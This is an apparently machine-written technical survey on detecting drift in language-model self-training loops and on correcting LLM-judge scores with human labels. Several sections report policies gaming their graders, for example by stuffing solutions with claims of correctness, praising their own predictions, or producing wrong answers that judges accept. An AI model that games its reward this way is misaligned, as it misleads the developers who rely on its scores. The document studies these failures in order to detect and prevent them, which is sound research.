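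When the critic helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed how many right answers the judge rejected. Self-training benefits more from this than from fewer wrongful rejections, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model a mistake, while rejecting a right one mostly wastes a good example. The critic gives the judge access to the stronger model's ability to check answers but adds no outside information, so a loop that already uses the strongest available model as its judge has less to gain. Elasky and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the labels and did not train a model on them.

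## Detecting and stopping drift in a self-training loop

A self-training loop can improve a model for hundreds of steps and then undo the improvement while its reward keeps rising. *Drift* is a decline in true performance that the loop's training signal does not correct. Drift includes over-optimisation of a fixed reward, but the loop can also drift by corrupting its labels or changing its grader. The main protection is an *external anchor*, a signal the loop cannot alter, such as human labels, executed tests or a fixed answer key.

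### Four causes and their signs

Drift has four main causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated label errors | The model trains on its own wrong labels and then produces more of them | Pseudo-label accuracy falls, often before test accuracy does |
| Exploited grader | The policy finds wrong answers that the grader accepts | A frozen copy of the original grader accepts more of the policy's wrong answers |
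| Lenient grader | The grader shares weights with the policy, and training changes both | The current grader accepts more of a fixed set of old wrong answers |
| Narrowed outputs | The policy settles on a few kinds of answer, even though the reward is sound | Answers become more alike, and many attempts solve fewer problems than before |

To tell whether the policy is exploiting the grader or the grader has become more lenient, a developer has to save a copy of the grader and a set of wrong answers before training. Suppose the original grader accepts 30 per cent of the saved wrong answers, and later the current grader accepts 80 per cent of the policy's new wrong answers. If the original grader also accepts about 80 per cent of the new wrong answers, the policy has found errors that the grader can't detect. If the current grader accepts about 80 per cent of the saved wrong answers, the grader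 has become more lenient. Both can happen at once. The comparison should use only wrong answers, because a real improvement in the policy would also raise the acceptance rate.

### When agreement replaces correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model without an answer key. For each problem, the model wrote 32 solutions. The most common final answer became the pseudo-label, and every solution that reached it received a reward of 1. On two of the three training sets, the resulting model did about as well on unseen competition problems as one trained with an answer key.

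The third training set, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. At first, self-training raised accuracy on the unseen problems as fast as training with the answer key did. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting model's accuracy, and then fell sharply. With the answer key, the model kept improving slowly.

The reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped when accuracy began to fall. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer for every problem. This earns the highest possible reward because 32 identical answers all match the majority answer.

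He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show how the reward drives agreement. If the majority answer to a problem has probability *p*, and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the ideal update moves it to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With β = 1, an answer that starts at 40 per cent moves to 64, 83 and then 93 per cent, whether or not it is right. He et al. prove that if the majority answer never changed, the model would converge on it and accuracy would level off at the majority-vote ceiling. The collapse goes much further because training on one problem also changes the model's answers to others, which turns correct majorities into wrong ones.

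Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, tested whether wrong labels cause the collapse. They trained models on mathematics problems with true labels, with majority-vote labels, and with majority-vote labels with the wrong ones removed. With all the majority-vote labels, performance rose and then collapsed, and label accuracy was already falling before the collapse. Without the wrong labels, training remained stable. Removing them required an answer key, so the experiment doesn't offer a remedy, but it is strong evidence that label errors drive this kind of collapse.

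Collapse also depends on the number of problems. When He and colleagues trained a small model for 600 steps, it collapsed with 512 or more problems but not with 32 or 128. Training on 32 problems improved scores on other problems even when almost all the majority answers were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that a model can memorise a few answers without changing much in general. Their model's KL divergence from the starting model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to coupling between tasks. Training on majority votes therefore seems safer for adapting a model to a small, fixed set of problems than for long training on a large one.

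Other rewards based on a model's own confidence also fail, in different ways. He and colleagues tuned five of them, including majority voting, and nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Rewarding the probability of the whole response produced very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low uncertainty per word produced repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. *Self-certainty*, which rewards confident word choices, degraded slowly in their tests, but *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that it collapsed in every setting tested.

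### Wrong answers that satisfy the grader

A grader that reads each answer avoids the majority vote's most obvious flaw, but the policy can learn to write what the grader accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) gave a language model its own solutions to school mathematics problems and asked whether each answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90, almost exactly as it did in training with an answer key.

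With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled up with stock claims that the answer had to be correct, or repeated the final answer many times. The evaluator used the policy's current weights, so it may also have become more lenient. But accuracy also peaked and then declined with two evaluators whose weights were frozen, as happens when a policy over-optimises a fixed reward.

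Averaging the verdicts of four models smoothed the reward but did not prevent the collapse. Rentschler and Roberts got better results by showing the evaluator the correct answer to some prompts before asking for its verdict. Accuracy stayed stable with known answers on 10 per cent of prompts and declined only slightly with 1 per cent.

The logarithm in the reward may help explain why so few answers were enough. On a prompt with a known answer, the evaluator may give "Yes" a probability of 0.001 for a wrong solution and 0.99 for a right one, a difference of 6.9 in reward. On a prompt without a known answer, two persuasive solutions might get 0.90 and 0.99, a difference of 0.1. Many training methods rescale the rewards so that every prompt has a similar influence, but Rentschler and Roberts left out that step, so a few prompts with known answers could outweigh many without them.

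Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, distinguished a policy exploiting its judge from a judge becoming more lenient. A 4-billion-parameter model answered school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, judged its own answers, and trained on the judgments with DPO. After two rounds, the judge accepted 94 per cent of the answers, up from 72 per cent, while accuracy stayed near 20 per cent. The starting judge, kept frozen, accepted 65 per cent of the wrong answers produced before the latest update and 89 per cent of the wrong answers produced after it. The number of wrong answers had barely changed, so the policy was making errors that were harder to detect.

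Other companies' models also accepted many of the errors. Even when all three judges on a panel had to agree, the panel accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Training against such a panel raised its acceptance rate for wrong answers to 73 per cent, and raised that of a larger judge outside the panel from 56 to 85 per cent.

Zhou's remedy was to make the judge write its own answer before assessing the policy's. The judge then accepted 1.2 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 72 per cent when it was only told to recompute the solution. In a variant, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, which was accepted only if the two matched. Training on those verdicts prevented the exploitation but left accuracy roughly flat. The judge could solve 93 per cent of the problems, so its answers were close to an answer key. On programming problems, writing an answer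 first helped larger judges but made the smallest one less reliable, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

The possible gap between reward and accuracy depends on how often the policy is wrong. If *a* is the policy's accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and *m* the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1-a.$$

The maximum gap shrinks as accuracy rises, from 80 points at 20 per cent accuracy to 10 points at 90 per cent. When Zhou let the model write out its reasoning, accuracy started at 84 per cent and the gap was about 9 points. Exploitation also varied by chance, appearing in three of five runs in a repeat with Gemma 3 12B. A single run without it is therefore weak evidence that a design is safe.

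Some of the reward can come from a check that ignores style. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a model to predict how software environments respond, and the model could raise its scores by inserting praise for its own predictions. The paper countered this partly by using fixed rules for some of the reward. Training against a learned grader does not always lead to exploitation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small model trained against a grader designed to report its own uncertainty accurately, and the average reward never exceeded the model's true accuracy.

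### When the grader shares the policy's weights

In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied a grader that becomes lenient. The policy had to follow instructions with several requirements, such as a length limit and required words. A separate model turned each prompt into a checklist, and the reward depended on how many items a verifier marked as satisfied. When the policy acted as its own verifier, its score on IFEval, a benchmark with rule-based checks, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 per cent in 400 steps. The pattern fits what they call always-yes collapse, in which the verifier approves almost everything.

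The gradient allows this because the same weights θ determine both the answers and their scores. If π_θ(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* and r_θ(*y*) its score, the expected reward is the sum of their products. By the product rule, its gradient is

$$\sum_y r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) \;+\; \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y).$$

The first term makes high-scoring answers more common. The second raises the scores of the answers the model already gives, and is zero if the verifier is fixed.

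Suppose 60 per cent of a policy's answers are good, and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones. The average reward is 0.66. If the policy improves until 80 per cent of its answers are good, the reward rises to 0.78. The reward also rises to 0.78 if the answers stay the same but the verifier starts accepting 60 per cent of the bad ones. Even when the training algorithm treats each score as a fixed number, an update to the answers can also change the verifier, and nothing in the reward corrects this change.

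Dash and colleagues add two terms to the objective:

$$J = J_{\text{answers}} + \lambda_v J_{\text{verifier}} - \lambda_p J_{\text{yes}}.$$

The verifier term trains the model to give correct verdicts on examples with known labels, which keeps the meaning of a satisfied requirement from changing. It also uses the policy's own recent answers when repeated verdicts on them mostly agree, so that the verifier's training includes the current policy's mistakes.

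The last term penalises "yes" verdicts on answers that failed at least one item on the checklist. This counters leniency, but it also penalises some correct verdicts. If an answer has the required three bullet points but omits a required word, the penalty still discourages the verifier from approving the bullet points. A strong penalty can therefore do harm, and reducing its weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the IFEval score from 74.8 to 75.6 per cent. Adding the recent answers raised the score to 76.3 per cent, and taking eight verdicts per item instead of three raised it to 77.0 per cent.

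The stabilised runs lasted only 100 steps, so they do not show whether the two terms would have prevented the decline over 400 steps. The gains were also small compared with those from a stronger, separate verifier, which raised the score to 84 or 85 per cent after 500 steps. Another test used a frozen copy of the starting policy as the verifier, and the score after 200 steps was 73.8 per cent. Freezing the verifier prevented it from becoming more lenient during training, but the policy could not learn from a verifier that was no better than itself.

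Shared weights can also cause drift unrelated to leniency. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), one small set of trainable weights was trained both to write programs and to do a second task with short outputs. The pass rate in training rose, but the score on a separate programming benchmark fell, and the average length of the training outputs dropped from 185 to 86 tokens. Stronger KL penalties did not prevent the drift.

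### Collapse when tests supply the reward

In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward came from running tests, so there was no learned grader to exploit. The model's pass rate rose from 25 to 81 per cent in about 50 steps and then fell to almost zero by step 200.

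That curve comes from a single run. Lin's repeated experiments used chains of ten 20-step runs, with each run continuing from the one before. The decline was much smaller in these, with runs peaking at 34 per cent on average and ending at 17. With GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, the averages were 37 and 20 per cent. The table shows the pass rate at the end of the whole chain. In the versions with early stopping, each run continued from the best checkpoint of the previous run.

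| Training method | Final pass rate | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 3 |

One of the three chains that combined GRPO with early stopping fell to zero in its last run, while the other two ended at 23 and 28 per cent. The untrained model had scored 25 per cent, so none of the averages shows a lasting gain.

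The drop from peak to end probably overstates the decline, because the highest of 20 noisy readings will usually exceed the last one even when the model is not getting worse. Lin's measurements are also inconsistent. After five REINFORCE runs, the models averaged 12.3 per cent on one evaluation but 41.5 per cent when Lin retested the final checkpoints on problems of matched difficulty.

Lin attributes the collapse to the policy narrowing around brittle patterns, but measured only the pass rate during training, not the variety of the programs. Narrowing alone would not explain why the score that training was meant to raise fell to almost zero. An unstable update rule is another likely cause. These experiments show that training can be unstable even when the reward is sound, but they are weak evidence about how often narrowing is the cause.

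KL penalties did not help in this case. In a series of 50-step runs, every version reached a pass rate of at least 94 per cent, but those with a KL penalty all ended at 10 per cent or less. Lin suggests that the penalty kept each new run close to the damaged model left by the previous one. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that any fixed limit on how far a model's language may change also limits the reward it can reach, so a penalty has a drawback even when it works.

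A reward based only on final answers can also accept faulty reasoning. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a model for five rounds on its own solutions to school mathematics problems. With no filter, accuracy fell from 80.5 to 73.2 per cent. Keeping only solutions with the right final answer raised it to 86.6 per cent in the third round, but it then fell to 85.8. An automatic check found an arithmetic error, an inconsistency or an impossible value in about a third of those solutions. When Zhang removed these as well, accuracy reached 91.0 per cent and was still rising.

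### Losing variety over repeated rounds

Retraining a model on its own outputs can reduce variety even if every output is acceptable. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers use an unusual method. A sample of 100 answers will contain no examples of the method 37 per cent of the time, and a model that fits such a sample perfectly will never use the method again. Sampling at a temperature below 1 speeds up the loss. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) shows that repeated retraining on low-temperature samples pushes a model towards always choosing the same next word.

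Selection narrows the outputs further. According to *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026), earlier theory shows that retraining on filtered outputs implicitly optimises the filter's preferences. Suppose a model uses two working methods, A and B, equally often, and the filter keeps A twice as often as B. If the model fits each new training set perfectly, the ratio of A to B doubles every round, and after ten rounds B accounts for about 0.1 per cent of answers.

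If a tenth of each training set comes from the original data, where the methods are equally common, the share *p* of method A settles where

$$p = 0.9 \times \frac{2p}{1+p} + 0.1 \times 0.5.$$

The solution is about 0.905, so method B levels off at about 9.5 per cent. The original data keeps method B available but does not restore the original balance.

*Model collapse* is degradation caused by repeated training on generated data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes an early stage, in which rare cases disappear, and a late stage, in which outputs become narrow and no longer resemble the original data. Early damage may not affect average accuracy, since rare cases contribute little to it.

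There is good evidence that original data helps, but estimates of how much a loop needs conflict. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that, in linear regression, keeping all the earlier data prevents the error from growing without limit. It also cites later work arguing that this only delays collapse and that each round needs fresh real data. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent generated data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *Dreaming Learning* finds no consensus on the right ratio. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that recovery after a collapse is nearly impossible, so a developer should keep the original data and early checkpoints from the start.

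Most of this research concerns models that imitate generated data. Shafayat and colleagues note that it is still unclear how far the results apply to reinforcement learning, where the model learns from a reward instead.

### What to measure

Some of the most useful measurements need material from before training, so the procedure starts there.

1. Set aside problems with known answers, or prompts on which people will compare outputs, and never train on them.
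2. Save the starting policy, the starting grader, and a few hundred of the policy's answers with labels showing which are right.
3. Estimate the risk of exploitation by multiplying the policy's error rate by the share of wrong answers the grader accepts. In Zhou's experiments, settings with a higher product were more exposed.
4. During training, plot the average reward and the accuracy on the reserved problems on the same chart.
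5. Check the accuracy of a random sample of the current pseudo-labels.
6. Measure how often the original and current graders accept old and new wrong answers.
7. Track variety by counting distinct answers to each prompt, checking whether different prompts get the same answer, and measuring how many problems the policy can solve in, say, 32 attempts.
8. Plot response length and KL divergence, which are cheap to record at every step.

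A widening gap between reward and accuracy shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the cause. If pseudo-label accuracy is falling and different prompts are getting the same answer, the model is probably repeating its own label errors. If the reward comes from running a test and the policy solves fewer problems when given 32 attempts at each, its range of outputs has more likely narrowed. If even the test reward is falling, the developer should suspect the optimiser first.

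Some common measurements can mislead. In He and colleagues' experiments, uncertainty fell while the model was still improving, so lower uncertainty alone is no reason to stop. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines a grader's drift as one minus the correlation between its current and original scores for the same answers. If a grader starts adding one point to every score, the correlation stays perfect and the measured drift is zero. A rise in the average score on old answers would reveal this leniency.

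### When to stop

A developer should stop training when accuracy on the reserved problems has fallen clearly below its peak at two checks in a row. Shafayat and colleagues found that reserving 1 per cent of DAPO, about 174 problems, identified a stopping point close to the best for all their other tests. At an accuracy of 50 per cent, the standard error with 174 problems is 3.8 percentage points, so a drop of less than about 8 points could be chance. With 1,000 problems, the standard error is 1.6 points. The number of problems therefore matters more than their share of the training set.

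A fall in pseudo-label accuracy is worth investigating, but it isn't always a reason to stop training. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a model checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles. The accuracy of its rewards dropped around step 200 and then recovered, while its solutions kept improving.

No fixed number of training steps is safe. When He and colleagues tested seven models with settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted between 14 and 195 steps. Those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with an answer key, so a short trial can help a developer choose a model. The researchers define collapse as the point where reward accuracy falls below 1 per cent, so detecting it takes correct answers, although they say the trial needs none.

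After stopping, the developer should return to the best checkpoint rather than continue from the latest one. Lin took checkpoints from the 200-step run and trained each for 20 more steps. The checkpoint from step 50 ended with a pass rate of 81 per cent, and the one from step 150 ended with zero. The developer should also test the chosen checkpoint on a second reserved set, because a score picked as the best of many overstates the checkpoint's performance.

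### How much anchor to keep, and what the remedies cost

The experiments with known answers differ on how many are needed. Rentschler and Roberts needed them for 1 to 10 per cent of prompts. *TraPO* (2025) reports results close to full supervision with 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues found that correcting randomly chosen labels did not prevent collapse, but correcting those that would most change the training signal did. Identifying those labels exactly requires the correct answers, so they trained a small network to predict which labels they were. With known answers for 20 per cent of the problems, their method consistently did better than training on majority votes alone.

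A reasonable starting point is to use known answers for about 10 per cent of the training prompts, and to add more if pseudo-label accuracy falls. The reserved problems must be separate from these prompts, because a policy can improve on the prompts whose known answers help set its reward while getting worse on others.

| Remedy | Cost | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Reserved labels and regular tests | One of Lin's three GRPO chains still fell to zero |
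| Pseudo-labels from the frozen starting model | One round of labelling | Training was stable, but the labels never improve |
| Only the easiest third of the problems | Two thirds of the training problems | Delayed the collapse in Shafayat and colleagues' tests without ruling it out |
| Known answers for some prompts | Labels for 1 to 20 per cent of prompts | Randomly chosen corrections failed for Wang and colleagues |
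| KL penalty | A lower possible reward | Failed to prevent collapse for Lin and in nearly all of He and colleagues' settings |
| Several judges | Extra computation for every answer | Policies fooled the panels in both experiments |
| A judge that answers first | A judge that can solve the task, and answers that a program can match | Made the weakest judge worse |
| A separate grader | Memory and computation for a second model | The policy can still exploit it |
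| Original data in every round | Storage and training time | May only delay the loss of variety |

The quality of the anchor matters as well as the amount. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-training works where a program can check the answers and degrades where it can't. For essays or advice, the anchor usually has to be human judgement. But people can prefer a convincing answer to a correct one, so at least one reviewer should be able to check the content. Reviewers also need to keep labelling new outputs as the policy changes.

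## Using learned graders to score evaluations

To know when to stop a self-training loop, developers need a score that the loop cannot corrupt. When there is no answer key and human graders are too slow or expensive, developers often use a language model as the judge, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-4.

If the grader used in training accepts bad answers, the model gets worse, and a test grader that accepts the same answers won't detect the decline. Two graders can share a weakness because they were trained on the same preference data, were built from the same base model, or have a common bias, such as favouring long answers. A model that has learned to score well with one will then often score well with the other.

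### A score that rises as the model gets worse

Suppose a judge passes 90 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones. If 67 per cent of a model's answers are good, the judge reports

$$0.67 \times 0.9 + 0.33 \times 0.3 = 0.70.$$

This is close to the truth because the judge's mistakes nearly cancel. In every 100 answers, it wrongly passes about 10 and wrongly fails about 7.

The developer then trains the model against a similar judge, and the model learns to write bad answers that such judges accept. The test judge now passes 60 per cent of bad answers, and only half of the model's answers are good. The reported score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75, which is 5 points higher than before, even though the share of good answers has fallen by 17 points.

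The test judge has not changed, but its original 30 per cent pass rate depended on the kinds of bad answers the old model wrote, and the new model writes different ones. In Zhou's experiments with school mathematics, training a model against a panel of judges likewise made a larger judge outside the panel accept far more wrong answers.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes the reported score *p* as

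$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0),$$

where θ is the true share of good answers, *q*₁ the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *q*₀ the share of bad answers that it fails. Rearranging gives *p* = (1 − *q*₀) + *J*θ, where *J* = *q*₁ + *q*₀ − 1 measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. In the example, *J* is 0.6 before training and 0.3 afterwards. With fixed pass rates, a true improvement of 10 points therefore raises the score by 6 points under the old rates and by 3 under the new ones. With the old rates, the judge is exactly right only about a model that is 75 per cent accurate. It overrates weaker models and underrates stronger ones, giving a model that is 90 per cent accurate a score of 84.

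Studies that use only one family of models cannot measure the effect of shared ancestry. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), all the agents and judges came from one company's model family, so the paper could not separate the faults of model judges in general from those of that family. Experts scored only 15 of its 54 code-quality examples, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39, so most of the agreement figures compare one model with another.

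### Does a judge favour its own answers?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. A judge that picks its own answer in 70 per cent of comparisons may be biased, or it may write better answers than its rivals. Researchers have suggested that self-preference arises because judges recognise their own writing, or because they reward text they find predictable, which would include their own.

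Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate self-preference from answer quality. Twenty models answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each model chose its own answer from such a pair. To remove general preferences for a style or a position, they subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that did not include the model's answers. They excluded judges that could not pick the better of two clearly unequal answers at least 80 per cent of the time, because a judge that guesses would look unbiased.

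More capable models were not reliably fairer judges, and some of the most capable strongly preferred their own answers. Having judges compare answers on one quality at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced this bias by 31.5 per cent on average.

These measurements still depend on learned graders. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the margin for treating two answers as equal, so some pairs treated as equal must have differed in quality. If a strong judge scored its own answer higher because of a real advantage that the two graders missed, it would appear biased. This could explain part of the association between capability and self-preference.

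*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models choose from a list instead of writing. Each of ten models repeatedly picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten then scored all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one.

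Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than they gave the other models' selections. Kimi K2.6, for example, gave its own an average of 4.88 and the others' 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that accounted for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections. Self-preference then averaged 0.18 points, and fell to 0.003 when they left out two judges that gave almost every selection one of two adjacent scores.

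Telling the judges who had made a selection had a much larger effect. Chae and colleagues told each judge that some selections were its own and others were another language model's, sometimes falsely. The average score was about 4.9 for selections described as the judge's own and 4.5 for those described as another model's, regardless of who had really made them. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections described as their own. Compared with the blind scores, the "own" label raised scores and the "other" label lowered them.

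The two studies are compatible because Yang and colleagues tested ordinary text, where a familiar style could influence the judge, while Chae and colleagues removed that influence. Chae and colleagues' result therefore shows that a developer should hide authorship from the judge, but not that judges are unbiased about their own essays. An agent asked to review "your previous answer" has in effect received the "own" label, so it would be safer to send the answer to a fresh copy of the judge without that description.

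### Inconsistent judges and consistent mistakes

A judge can also give inconsistent verdicts. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. They counted how often the verdict changed, and how many verdicts they would have to alter to produce a coherent ranking. For instance, no ranking of three answers can fit the verdicts of a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

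GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judges tested, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model. Judges were about three times as inconsistent in these cases as when the answers came from six models of very different ability. In self-training, the judge usually has to choose among one model's answers, so a judge that looks reliable when it compares a strong chatbot with a weak one may be much less reliable when it labels training pairs.

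Panels of judges improved consistency by up to 15 per cent. Having a judge write its own scoring criteria before comparing answers reduced reversals by 16.1 per cent. People were also inconsistent in about a third of pairs on complex tasks.

Even a perfectly consistent judge can be wrong. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of wrong verdicts, *judgment error* and *judgment bias*. It is an error if a judge passes a wrong calculation because it can't do the arithmetic, and bias if it switches to a wrong answer because someone has added an invented reference.

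To measure a judge's bias, Zhou, Huang and colleagues start with pairs of answers that people have ranked and add one irrelevant feature. A second model removes any pair where this changes which answer is better. They count only pairs the judge originally got right, so a changed verdict reflects the added feature rather than a lack of knowledge.

The 12 biases fall into four groups: surface features, such as length, confident wording and attractive formatting; context, such as a claim that most people prefer one answer; the order of the answers; and cues about gender or race. Tests of 18 judges found substantial biases that varied from judge to judge. Training judges on examples in which the worse answer has the irrelevant feature reduced these biases, but it could leave a bias that the examples don't cover.

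Comparing a judge's scores with people's doesn't show whether the judge measures the right thing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) distinguishes *reliability*, getting the same result on repeated measurements, from *validity*, measuring the intended quality. Its examples come from studies that used the same collection of human-scored summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries. In later studies, judges rated summaries individually or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, and with different definitions of fluency. A high correlation between such scores doesn't show that the people and the judge assessed the same quality. Human labels are a useful standard only if the labellers understand the criterion and have the expertise to apply it.

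### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label a small sample of answers, a developer can estimate the judge's mistakes and correct for them. Solving Fiedler's equation for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + \hat q_0 - 1}{\hat q_0 + \hat q_1 - 1}.$$

For the original model in the example, this gives (0.702 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.67, the correct value.

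The estimator assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled sample and on the test. After training, the old error rates give an estimate of (0.75 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.75, which is the same as the uncorrected score, and the developer reports an improvement from 67 to 75 per cent. The new error rates give (0.75 − 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.50. The developer can detect this difference only by collecting new labels on the new model's answers.

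*Prediction-powered inference* avoids this assumption by labelling answers from the model being tested. It takes the judge's average score on a large sample of *N* answers and adds the average difference between human and judge scores on a small sample of *n*:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (s_j - \tilde s_j).$$

Here *s* is the human score and s̃ the judge's score, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose the judge passes 75 per cent of 10,000 answers from the new model. People check 200 other answers and pass 100, while the judge passes 150 of them. The judge's pass rate on this sample is 25 percentage points higher than the human rate, so the corrected estimate is 75 − 25 = 50 per cent. The labelled answers must be a random sample from the same model and the same distribution of prompts.

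In this case, the corrected estimate is less precise than one from the 200 human labels alone, with a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points compared with 3.5. An improved version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best weight is about 0.4, which reduces the standard error to 3.3 points. If the judge gives no useful information, the weight goes to zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

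Fiedler tested these methods on biology questions with known answers, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The table shows estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy.

| Method | Gemma's lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers | +4.8 | not applicable |
| Uncorrected judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
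| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Applying one set of error rates to both models made the comparison much worse than leaving it uncorrected. Dividing by a small *J* magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Only PPI++ clearly identified the better model, but it exaggerated the lead. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put Qwen ahead before correction, so a judge related to a tested model does not necessarily favour it.

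Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing error rates between them, but a small difference in *J* does not guarantee that the shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and their difference in *J* was consistent with zero. Yet with Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded a tie.

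When human labels are scarce, estimates of the judge's error rates can be implausible by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the tested model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, restricting the error rates to a range that the labels make plausible. The restriction adds a little bias but reduces variance. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9 per cent compared with methods that treat all answers alike. Applying it separately to answers grouped by the judge's confidence reduced the error by up to about 30 per cent compared with the strongest alternative. The method still needs human labels on answers from the model being tested.

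### How many human labels a judge can replace

Human labels are still needed even when a judge can score a million answers for little money. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the tested model can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

They measure the saving by how many times more human labels it would take to get the same precision without the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores, this factor is at most

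$$\tau_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

The bound holds however many answers the judge scores, because the developer still has to use human labels to estimate the judge's bias.

By the main theorem, if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model's answers are, then ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most 2. For example, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge makes 10 mistakes. Even if the judge catches all 10 wrong answers, its 10 mistakes are then rejections of right answers, so half of its rejections are wrong. Here ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human labels with the judge are worth 180 without it.

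The theorem assumes that the true scores and the judge's scores are all pass or fail, that the labelled answers are a random sample, and that the estimator is unbiased and treats the judge as a black box. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for prediction-powered inference when the judge gives a probability instead of a verdict. If a judge makes a fraction ε of the tested model's mistakes, that limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of four.

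Savings can therefore be larger when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, or when there is enough data to train a specialised grader. More elaborate sampling can also help, though in Dorner and colleagues' experiments it rarely raised the saving above a factor of 2 at the frontier. On multiple-choice questions, the factor with pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On a chatbot benchmark, the factor for GPT-4 never reached 2.

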